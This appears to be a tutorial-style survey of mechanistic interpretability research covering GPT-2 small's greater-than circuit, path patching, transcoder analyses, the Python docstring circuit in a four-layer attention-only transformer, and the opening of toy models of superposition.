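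Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century, between 11 and 17, and YY is the last two digits of the start year. The noun is one of 120 that can have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" or "pilgrimage". An ending is correct if it is greater than YY, so 32 is wrong if the start year is 1732.

Tokenization limits which start years can be used. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones. It splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but 1700 is a single token, as are years in the twentieth century. The token "17" was therefore never followed by "00" in GPT-2's ordinary training text, so a low probability for "00" would reflect the tokenizer and would not show that the model compares numbers. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century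 as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending that the tokenizer could produce. This leaves start years ending in 02 to 98.

Patching also requires a second prompt for each sentence. Hanna and colleagues replaced YY with 01, so "1732" became "1701", and called the result the 01-dataset. The two prompts line up token for token and differ only in the start year. A component that normally favours endings above 32 will favour endings above 01 when given the 01 input. If the rest of the model still receives 1732, this makes wrong answers such as 10 and 25 more likely, an effect that is easy to measure.

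This choice also limits what the experiment can find. A component that makes GPT-2 predict a two-digit number, or predict that a war will last a few years, does much the same thing on both prompts, so swapping its activations changes little. The resulting circuit explains how the start year affects the answer, but not why GPT-2 predicts a year at all.

### Scoring a set of answers

In the Colosseum example there was one right answer and one wrong one, and a difference between two logits was enough. After 1732 there are 67 right endings. Hanna and colleagues add up the probability of all of them and subtract the probability of the wrong ones:

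$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Suppose that after 1732 a model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | 20 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 40 | 60 | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If "anything else" contains no two-digit years, the right endings add up to 0.80 and the wrong ones to 0.10, so the probability difference is 0.70. If patching a component moved 0.25 of the probability from right endings to wrong ones, the score would fall to 0.20. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A model that assigned equal probability to all hundred endings would average about zero across the start years.

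A model could get a perfect score by always answering 99. To rule this out, Hanna and colleagues also measured cutoff sharpness, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, which would be zero for such a model for nearly every start year. In the example, it is $0.20 - 0.04 = 0.16$.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely ending was correct every time. But the probabilities of correct endings fell off about 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training text seldom lasted longer.

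### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere that output goes. Patching MLP 10 this way affects the logits both directly and through the attention heads and MLP of layer 11, so a lower score doesn't show which route mattered. Path patching replaces the output along one chosen route only. Researchers first used it to trace connections between pairs of heads in the John-and-Mary circuit. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network.

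A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream shows how it works. Its output is

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times because there are four paths from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If all four labels hold the same prompt, this is the original network. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, a researcher puts the corrupted prompt into $x_3$ alone. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would also change $x_1$ and mix the two effects.

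The same method can test a whole explanation by corrupting every path that is unimportant according to the explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model on ordinary web text. On their scale, 0% means an explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the loss on every example. The textbook account with a previous-token head scored 28%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 49%. The textbook account is right about the main mechanism but evidently leaves out much of what the heads do on real text.

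*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the field's most standard technique. Path patching only identifies which parts of a model matter, so working out what those parts compute requires other methods.

### Searching backwards from the answer

The logits depend on the sum of what GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs write at the last position. The only other term in that sum is the embedding of the last token, which contains no information about YY. Testing the direct path from each of the 156 components to the logits therefore can't miss anything that acts directly. Hanna and colleagues ran this test on 490 prompts. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1. (Both numbers count from zero, so MLP 11 is the last MLP, and head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.)

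Since an MLP can't look back at earlier positions, something has to bring it the start year. To find out what, the researchers repeated the search one step further back:

1. MLP 11 gets most of its relevant input from MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
2. MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. It affects the answer both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both routes together.
3. MLP 9 relies mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
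4. MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

At the last position, these heads attend to the YY token. To see what they write there, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final state of the model. For a sentence with the start year 1732, the heads' output gives the token "32" a higher logit than any other token. Since "32" would be a wrong answer, the heads are evidently passing the start year on for the MLPs to use.

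The logit lens, applied to an MLP, gives a table with a row for each start year and a column for each possible ending. If the MLP compares numbers, the entries to the right of the diagonal should be high, because those endings are greater than the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 have this triangular pattern. Hanna and colleagues also patched each MLP's direct effect on the logits and its effect through later MLPs separately, and measured how far performance fell in each case.

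| MLP | Pattern in its output | Fall from patching the direct path | Fall from patching paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a diagonal at the start year, no triangle | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | endings above the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | endings above the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | roughly the 50 years after the start year | not reported | no later MLPs |

MLP 8 seems mainly to prepare the input for the other three, which then do the comparison in stages. MLP 11 adds something like a maximum length for the event.

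### Testing the circuit

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed normal prompts through the circuit's paths and 01 prompts through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which is 89% of the full model's 81.7%. Cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than in the full model. When they swapped the two inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. It was negative because a model given the start year 1701 assigns more probability to endings soon after 01, and these are wrong for most of the real start years.

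The 89% is the circuit's score divided by the model's. The other faithfulness ratio described earlier would probably be somewhat higher, because a fully corrupted model is likely to score below zero here too.

Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size in similar places. Those with none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs scored very badly. If a circuit kept at least one route from the input through a head and an MLP to the logits, its score improved with each further component it shared with the original, and the MLPs made the biggest difference. This shows that not just any eleven late components would achieve the original circuit's high score.

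The circuit so far starts at the heads. To extend it back to the input, the researchers traced the heads' values at the YY position to MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, nearly the same as before. The researchers left the heads' queries uncorrupted, so this test doesn't show how the heads find the YY token. What the heads copy matters more than where they look, since corrupting the values destroyed performance, while corrupting the queries and keys reduced it by 15%.

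In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied how deleting some of GPT-2's weights affects its circuits, mainly the John-and-Mary circuit but also the greater-than circuit. They concluded that whether attention heads or MLP neurons are critical depends on how the circuit is built.

Learners may find that later papers list different heads for this circuit. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) lists six, two in layers 0 and 1 and four in layers 9 to 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues' seven heads are all in layers 5 to 9. The same study found that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the greater-than task, so a model can evidently do the task without most of the layers GPT-2 uses for it.

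### Inside the MLPs

To find out how MLP 10 compares numbers, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons. Patching most of them made almost no difference.

None of the important neurons computes greater-than alone, and the reason is simple. Neuron $n$ has a fixed output vector $w_n$, which it multiplies by its activation $a_n$. Its contribution to the logit of ending $y$ is

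$$a_n(YY) \cdot (W_U\, w_n)_y$$

Only the first factor depends on the start year, so changing the year can strengthen or weaken the neuron's whole pattern of effects on the possible endings, but can't change the pattern's shape. Greater-than needs a different shape for every start year, because the boundary between wrong and right endings has to move.

Several neurons together can move the boundary. Suppose one neuron is active for start years of 20 and above and lowers the logits of endings up to 20, and another is active for start years of 40 and above and lowers the logits of endings up to 40. A start year of 25 activates only the first neuron, which puts the boundary at 20, while a start year of 45 activates both and moves it to 40. With more neurons, the boundary could move in smaller steps.

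The real neurons are less regular than this. The fourth most important one favours late years whatever the start year, and the third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50. But the top ten together roughly compute greater-than, and adding more neurons, up to the top 100 or 200, makes the step just after the start year clear. Because the logit lens ignores the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before unembedding, Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with path patching and found the same patterns at a different scale.

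It is less clear what the neurons read from the residual stream. When the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the MLPs' inputs to two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve. GPT-2's embeddings of the numbers already have much of this order. Removing the dimensions that contained it hardly changed the model's performance, even though an ordered line of numbers would be an obvious basis for comparing them. When the researchers erased all linearly readable information about YY from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs may read the year nonlinearly, or get it partly by another route. The ordered years are an example of structure that is easy to see in a model but that the model may not depend on.

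### Prompts that trigger the wrong answer

Hanna and colleagues tried the circuit on other prompts to see whether it was a general mechanism for comparing numbers or specific to one sentence template. For prompts where GPT-2's answers suggested that it was using the circuit, they corrupted the rest of the model and measured how much of its performance remained.

| Prompt | Correct endings | GPT-2's answer | Share recovered by the circuit |
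|---|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | above YY | 98.8% |
| a price range for a luxury good, starting at 17YY dollars | above YY | above YY | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | above YY | 67.8% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | YY itself | uses other components |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |
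| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |

For the list of years, GPT-2 used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding these raised the share recovered to 90.3%.

The last two rows are the most informative. A war that ended in 1732 can't have started in 1750, but GPT-2 favours such answers and uses the greater-than circuit to produce them. Damaging the circuit made the answers to these prompts better. An explanation that also accounts for a mistake like this is more convincing than one that covers only GPT-2's successes. In a random list of years, any number could come next, but after a short list GPT-2 mostly picks one above the last, again using this circuit. The preference disappears by about 20 entries.

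GPT-2 fails in the opposite way on the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17". The circuit would give a correct answer, but the model uses other heads and MLPs and repeats YY. It also doesn't use the circuit for a sequence with an exact answer, such as "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", which it often continues with 04 instead of 05.

Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. It works on dates, prices and lists, which is more than one would expect from memorised sentences. Yet GPT-2 has no matching ability for less-than, and the MLPs could contain a lookup table that lists the larger numbers for each start year. The experiments can't exclude this, because they show that the same components are active in several contexts, and a lookup table could be too.

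### Greater-than as an exercise

For someone who has already found induction heads, the MLPs are the new part, because attention does a fairly simple job here. The learner also has to choose how to score the model, since the correct answer is a set of tokens. A single score hides details such as the drop in probability for endings more than 15 or 20 years after the start year, so it's worth plotting the probability of every ending for every start year before patching anything.

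The paper also includes advice on choosing a new task for path patching. The model must be able to do the task in a single prediction, and right and wrong answers should be clearly distinct. The corrupted prompt should differ from the normal one by only a token or two and have a different correct answer. The score should change gradually, because a count of right and wrong answers would miss small effects. All of Hanna and colleagues' final experiments took less than a day on a single A100 GPU, and the path patching took under an hour. Because the paper lists the circuit's nodes and connections, the circuit later served as a target for ACDC, an automatic search method.

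A learner who repeats all of this will still not have a full algorithm for greater-than. Researchers can say which layers compute the comparison and that many neurons share the computation, but not what rule the neurons follow. By contrast, they can write down the formula that a small transformer uses for modular addition.

### Looking inside the MLPs with transcoders

Individual neurons are a poor unit of analysis because many respond to unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that avoids some of this problem. It has many more hidden units, called features, than the original layer, and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few of them active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained one for MLP 10 and revisited the greater-than task.

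Their analysis again showed head 9.1 feeding MLP 10. They then kept only the features, or only the neurons, whose activations varied most across the start years, and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and many more neurons were needed to match it. Oddly, performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised all the endings about equally. The three features that varied most were active for start years in a certain range and raised the endings that came after it. This looks like the coarse steps in the imaginary example above, though Dunefsky and colleagues only suggest it as an approximate account. Their transcoder never quite reached the full model's score.

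*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reached a compatible result by decomposing the MLPs' weights. Two of the three units in layer 10 that mattered most for greater-than responded to numbers and years in ordinary text, such as "published in 1758". These descriptions are less reliable than the ranking of the units by importance, because they came from GPT-5.5's summaries of the passages that activated each unit.

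Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* covers all the MLPs at once. Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose greater-than because it already had a known circuit that relied on MLPs, which made it a good test for a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had used this tool to study Anthropic's models. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

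$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A single feature can therefore represent something that several MLPs build up together, as MLPs 9, 10 and 11 seem to do here. For a given prompt, the researcher replaces the MLPs with the features, adds back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and holds the attention patterns fixed. The influence of one active feature on another is then the product of an activation and a weight. Drawing these influences as arrows from the prompt to the predicted token gives an attribution graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what happens to the information the heads bring from the start year, but not why they attend to it.

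Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph showed information flowing from the token "11" to the last position, with the most activity in the later layers, much as Hanna and colleagues had found. Goodfire selected the features in the graph with the most influence on the ten most likely endings. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and recorded which endings each feature promoted.

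The most influential features promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before larger numbers in a series. But the start year had little effect on what several of them promoted. One feature in layer 8 always promoted endings above 60, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30, and another contributed only when the start year was 11.

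A few features had no obvious connection with the task. One promoted even endings after odd start years, and in ordinary text it activated before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five. One influential feature promoted small endings after small start years, which worked against the right answer.

This view of the circuit is messier than the original and resembles a collection of rules of thumb and special cases more than a single comparison. The narrow features look like entries in the lookup table that Hanna and colleagues couldn't rule out. But Goodfire chose its features using one prompt, which favours features specific to years near 11. Goodfire thinks combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the original. It also found that a feature's effect on the logits sometimes didn't match the text that activated it, and couldn't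 identify why.

The tool may also cause some of the narrowness. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group that included Hanna and members of Goodfire, reviewed the result and thought the narrow features probably resulted from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. They had seen transcoders break up smooth geometric structure before. Other researchers had found evidence that language models add numbers using a helix-shaped representation, but attribution graphs for addition showed separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Transcoders could be breaking up GPT-2's ordered start years in the same way.

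Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement model can give the same outputs as the original by a different mechanism. They check their graphs by changing features and seeing whether the model responds as predicted. Goodfire ranked its features by their calculated influence, so its list is best read as hypotheses. One test would be to suppress the feature that responds only to 11 and see whether GPT-2 gets worse after 1711 but not after 1745.

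## The docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only transformer

A docstring is a short description, in quotation marks, at the top of a Python function. It often lists the function's arguments in the same order as the definition, so the next argument name is usually easy to predict. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) worked out how a small language model predicts it. The circuit includes an induction head, but ordinary induction isn't enough, because the words between the argument names in the docstring differ from those in the definition.

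Heimersheim and Janiak did the project in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI alignment research with experienced mentors. Their mentor was Nanda, and they studied the deepest attention-only model he had trained. (Some later summaries wrongly place the circuit in GPT-2 small.) In a published list of open problems, Nanda had suggested looking for tasks that a model can do but a model with one layer fewer can't. Heimersheim and Janiak searched the code in the training data for places where the four-layer model did much better than the three-layer one, and docstrings were the clearest case.

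### The task and its prompts

The prompts use random words in a fixed frame. A typical one looks like this:

```
def f(self, page, user, name, size, color, text):
    """simple test function

    :param name: summer garden
    :param size: winter market
    :param
```

The right answer is "color", because it follows "size" in the definition. A model could find it by locating the last documented name in the definition and moving to the next one. But on an ordinary docstring, which starts with the first argument, the model could also get the right answer by counting lines and giving the third argument on the third line, or by ruling out the names already documented and choosing the earliest one left.

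Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model used both the first method and line counting to some degree. To isolate the first, they added extra arguments to the definition. In the prompt above, counting lines gives the wrong answer "name", and ruling out documented names gives the wrong answer "page".

The model was right about 75% of the time on ordinary docstrings, but only 56% of the time with the extra arguments. Choosing at random among the six names would give 17%. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a slightly higher accuracy, between 60% and 65%.

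For patching, Heimersheim and Janiak used a more sensitive score, the logit of the right name minus the highest logit of any wrong name. It averaged 0.5, so the right name was typically about $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ times as probable as the most likely wrong name. Like the greater-than score, it doesn't show why the model predicts an argument name at all.

### Tracing the prompt through the heads

In the definition, a comma separates "size" from "color". A previous-token head at "color" would therefore copy the comma, which is no help in finding the argument after "size". The model gets around this by moving information about "size" in two steps. The full account runs as follows:

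1. At "size" in the docstring, head 0.2 attends to the "param" before it and records that "param" came first.
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to the docstring's "size", which followed the previous "param", and copies information about "size" to the final position.
3. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to "size" and copies information about it to the comma.
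4. At "color" in the definition, head 2.0 attends to that comma and copies the information about "size" once more.
5. At the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for a position marked with "size". They find "color", attend to it and raise its logit.

Heimersheim and Janiak call heads 3.0 and 3.6 argument movers. If $e$ is the embedding of "size", the score that head 3.0 gives to "color" includes the term

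$$\left(W^{1.4}_{OV}\, e\right)^\top W^{3.0}_{QK}\; W^{2.0}_{OV}\, W^{1.4}_{OV}\, e$$

The part in brackets is in the query and came from the docstring, while the part to the right of $W^{3.0}_{QK}$ is in the key and came from the definition. In ordinary induction, the query contains the current token's embedding, but here an earlier head has to supply the word to match. The circuit therefore uses all three kinds of composition. Head 2.0 reads head 1.4's output through its values, and the argument movers read head 2.0 through their keys and head 1.4 through their queries.

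Heimersheim and Janiak inferred these connections from patching and attention patterns, not from the weights. A learner could test the formula by checking whether the matrix between the two embeddings has a large diagonal, as Elhage and colleagues did for induction heads. Head 0.5 complicates this test because it mostly attends to the current token and adds a transformed copy of that token's embedding. Later heads may read this copy as well as the original, so a calculation that uses only the original embeddings could miss much of the effect.

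### Three corrupted prompts

To find the heads, Heimersheim and Janiak made three corrupted versions of each prompt, each with different argument names replaced by random words. They patched activations from the corrupted runs into normal ones, in batches of 50 prompts. They first patched the residual stream at every layer and position, which showed where the information was, and then patched individual heads to see which ones had moved it.

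| Names replaced | Where the information went | Heads that moved it |
|---|---|---|
| "color" in the definition | stayed at "color" until the last layer, then moved to the final "param" | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "name" and "size" in the definition | from "size" to the comma, then to "color", then to the final "param" | 1.4, then 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "name" and "size" in the docstring | from "size" to the final "param" | 1.4 |

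Almost all of the effect in the last two rows came from "size". The model hardly used the earlier name, so it needs only the most recent documented argument to find its place in the definition.

The argument movers attended to every argument in the definition, but about twice as much to the right one. This fits the model's small average lead for the right answer.

Like the 01-dataset in the greater-than work, these prompts miss any head that does the same job in every version. They miss head 0.2 because the "param" it records never changes. Heimersheim and Janiak had to run an extra experiment that replaced "param", and they were less confident about this head than about the others. The choice of replacement also matters. At one point they used "arg", which seems equivalent, and got confusing results because head 0.2 treats "param" differently from most other words.

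The argument movers also raise the question of why the model doesn't normally predict "winter", which comes two tokens after "size" in the docstring, just as "color" does in the definition. Patching argument names can't answer this, because "winter" would be just as wrong on the corrupted prompts.

### Position from the causal mask

The final "param" has two earlier copies, one followed by "name" and one by "size". A simple induction head would attend equally to both words, but head 1.4 attends more to "size", the later one. Position embeddings seem to explain little of this difference, because head 1.4's attention hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the position embeddings of the two words. Swapping those of the whole lines gave a similar result.

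They traced the preference to head 0.4 and the causal mask, the rule that stops a head from attending to later positions. The softmax divides a head's attention among all the positions it can see, and there are more of these as the text goes on. Suppose a head favours the first token of the text by a factor of $r$ over every other token. At position $i$, counting from zero, the first token gets

$$A_{i,0} = \frac{r}{r+i}$$

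of the attention. If $r = 20$, this share is 50% at position 20 and 33% at position 40. The head's output therefore contains less and less of the first token's value, and a later head can use the amount as a rough measure of position. The head needs no position embeddings for this. Nanda had seen a similar mechanism in a model trained without any.

Head 0.4 behaves much like this. Its attention scores are roughly constant, and most of its attention goes to the first token, though that share falls as the text goes on. To test whether head 1.4 relied on head 0.4, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "name" and "size" in the docstring, and head 1.4 then preferred "name". This is strong evidence that head 1.4 gets its information about order from head 0.4. The evidence that head 0.4 gets this information from the causal mask is more indirect, because it consists of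 the roughly constant scores.

### One head with several jobs

In this circuit, head 1.4 acts as an induction head at the final "param" and as a fuzzy previous-token head at the comma. Heimersheim and Janiak call it fuzzy because it attends to the last few tokens and sometimes to the current one. To see what determines which role the head plays, they wrote short prompts with three different words between two copies of the same token. From the second copy, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head should attend to the last.

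| Token that appears twice | Head 1.4's attention from the second copy |
|---|---|
| "param", or a new line with six spaces | mostly the first word, as in induction |
| comma | the comma itself and the last few tokens |
| equals sign | the last few tokens, with less on the equals sign itself |
| most other words, such as "lemon" | only the marker at the start of the text |

Heimersheim and Janiak interpreted attention to the start marker as a sign that the head was inactive. The current token only partly explains the head's behavior. When they replaced the last of the three words between two commas with an equals sign, the head seemed to switch to induction. They thought this might help with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the previous token isn't the argument name. They couldn't explain how the head switches.

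Their prompts covered only a small part of what the head does. In a follow-up, MATS researchers mentored by Nanda and Lee Sharkey sampled 5,000 texts from the model's training data and collected about five million rows of head 1.4's attention, each showing how the head divides its attention from one position. They labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and rows that fitted no label. Some rows mixed previous-token attention with induction.

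Many unlabelled rows still followed a pattern. About 87% of rows for new lines indented by three or seven spaces had no label, and in most of these the head seemed to attend to an earlier line with deeper indentation. In another example, the head attended from the word "width" to recent arithmetic symbols.

In the follow-up, the researchers then tested whether three of these behaviours affected the model's predictions. They wrote prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the start marker at the relevant position.

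| Behaviour | Prompts | Accuracy, normal → ablated | Probability of the right token, normal → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had much less effect, so the losses came from what the head did at that point in the text. The researchers chose prompts that brought out each behaviour, so the table can't show how much the head matters in ordinary text, but it does show that the extra behaviours aren't just quirks of the attention pattern. The researchers suggested that one head has many jobs because this saves parameters. A name such as "induction head" may therefore describe only what a head does on the task that a researcher happened to choose.

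### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

Heimersheim and Janiak tested a circuit of eight heads (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) by running them normally while replacing every other head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. Head 1.2 has a minor role. It seems to stop the argument movers from attending to names in the docstring and repeating "size".

| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
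|---|---|
| none (chance) | 17% |
| the eight-head circuit | 42% |
| the circuit and head 1.0 | 48% |
| the circuit and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| the full model | 56% |
| the full model without heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

"A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer" describes the circuit as recovering up to half of the model's performance. The accuracy figures look somewhat better, since the circuit has 75% of the model's accuracy, or 64% of its improvement over chance.

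The eight heads look much worse by logit score, which averaged −0.62 for them and 0.48 for the full model in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The score is positive only when the right name beats every other name. With these heads alone, the strongest wrong name usually wins, so a negative average isn't surprising for a circuit that is right 42% of the time.

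The eight-head test also let the heads pass information to one another through any connection, including those outside the explanation. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to allow only the explanation's connections, but lacked the software. Conmy and colleagues, who included Heimersheim, later ran this stricter test with 37 connections, and the score fell to −1.6. The explanation evidently leaves out connections that matter, so the evidence for the main heads is better than the evidence that the diagram is complete.

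Miller and colleagues found that this circuit's faithfulness also depends on how it is tested. With only the listed connections intact, it scored much higher when the other activations were averages over many prompts than when they came from a single corrupted prompt. Scores were much lower when the heads were limited to the token positions in the explanation, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.

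In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three stricter tests to the circuit. It passed the test for unnecessary connections, although they could remove a few without harm. It failed the test that requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other equally often. It also failed the test that requires the rest of the model to retain no task-relevant information once the circuit is removed, which the induction circuit they tested passed. The docstring circuit did match the model better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections.

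### Why the three-layer model fails

The circuit seems to need only three layers, because each of its two routes passes through three heads. The route through the definition uses heads 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0 in turn, and the route through the docstring uses 0.2, 1.4 and 3.0. But Nanda's three-layer attention-only model couldn't do the task.

When a reader asked about this, Heimersheim and Janiak replied that it was probably a coincidence. They expected a three-layer model to learn the task if it had more heads or a wider residual stream, and they had found that an otherwise identical three-layer model with MLPs could do it easily. Nanda pointed out that he had trained these models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python, and that their residual streams had 512 dimensions. He wouldn't be surprised if the three-layer model had too little data or capacity.

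This explanation is plausible, but the MLP result doesn't confirm it, because MLPs may allow a different solution as well as adding capacity. Heimersheim and Janiak had some early success finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs, which makes a completely different solution less likely. A more direct test would be to train a wider three-layer attention-only model on the same data. Comparing models of different depths was a good way to find an interesting task, but it didn't show how many layers the task requires.

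### Docstrings as an exercise

The docstring task is a natural next step after induction heads. A learner who understands the two-head circuit can see why the comma causes a problem, guess that the model needs another step, and look for the head that provides it. The three corrupted prompts make the search manageable because each one lets the learner trace a different piece of information. Heimersheim and Janiak also published a notebook with interactive versions of their plots.

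AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues, includes *Docstring official*, a list of connections and token positions that can be used to check the details. Heimersheim defined the connections and, after a brief look, thought the positions reasonable. However, comments in the code mark a few positions as guesses, so the list isn't a reliable answer key.

The main drawback is how much remains unexplained. The model gets only slightly more than half of the prompts right, and the circuit does worse. Removing two heads from the full model raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, and Heimersheim and Janiak didn't establish what either head does. Few people have a reason to care about this model, whereas a learner who studies GPT-2 small can compare results with a much larger literature.

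Head 1.4 makes the exercise harder, but it's also the most interesting part because it does two jobs. A learner who ablates it everywhere breaks both routes to the answer at once and can't tell the two jobs apart. Patching the head separately at the comma and at the final "param" reveals them. The next step would be to find which earlier heads make it switch jobs, perhaps starting with prompts in which an equals sign before the second comma turns a previous-token head into an induction head.

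## Toy models of superposition

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers suspected that real networks do this, but it was hard to check because nobody has a list of the features a language model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by making up the features themselves and studying how very small networks arranged them.

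The toy models have no tokens or attention heads. A learner reads the weights directly instead of patching activations, and can often work out by hand what the weights should be.

### The data and the network

Each input is a vector $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is active with probability $p$, and its value is then drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Otherwise it is zero. When $p$ is small, the features are sparse, as many real features seem to be. For example, most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues define sparsity as $S = 1 - p$, so 90% sparsity means each feature is active on a tenth of the inputs.

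The network compresses $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The network uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct, so the entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$, is how much an active feature $j$ raises output $i$. If the two directions are at right angles, the dot product is zero. Otherwise, feature $j$ interferes with the reading of feature $i$.

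Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Importance models how some features help a real network more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector matters a lot to a network that tells dog breeds apart.

The usual way to inspect a trained network is to plot $W^\top W$ as a grid of colours. According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a learner's explainer, a coloured square on the diagonal means that the network represents that feature, an empty row means that the network has dropped it, and coloured squares off the diagonal are interference.

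In one of the first experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them in overlapping directions. At first only the less important features shared dimensions, but at high sparsity all the features did.

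### Why the ReLU matters

A network without the ReLU never does this. However sparse the features are, it keeps the five most important and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. For independent inputs with zero mean and equal variance, the loss of a linear network without a bias is proportional to

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \; + \; \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

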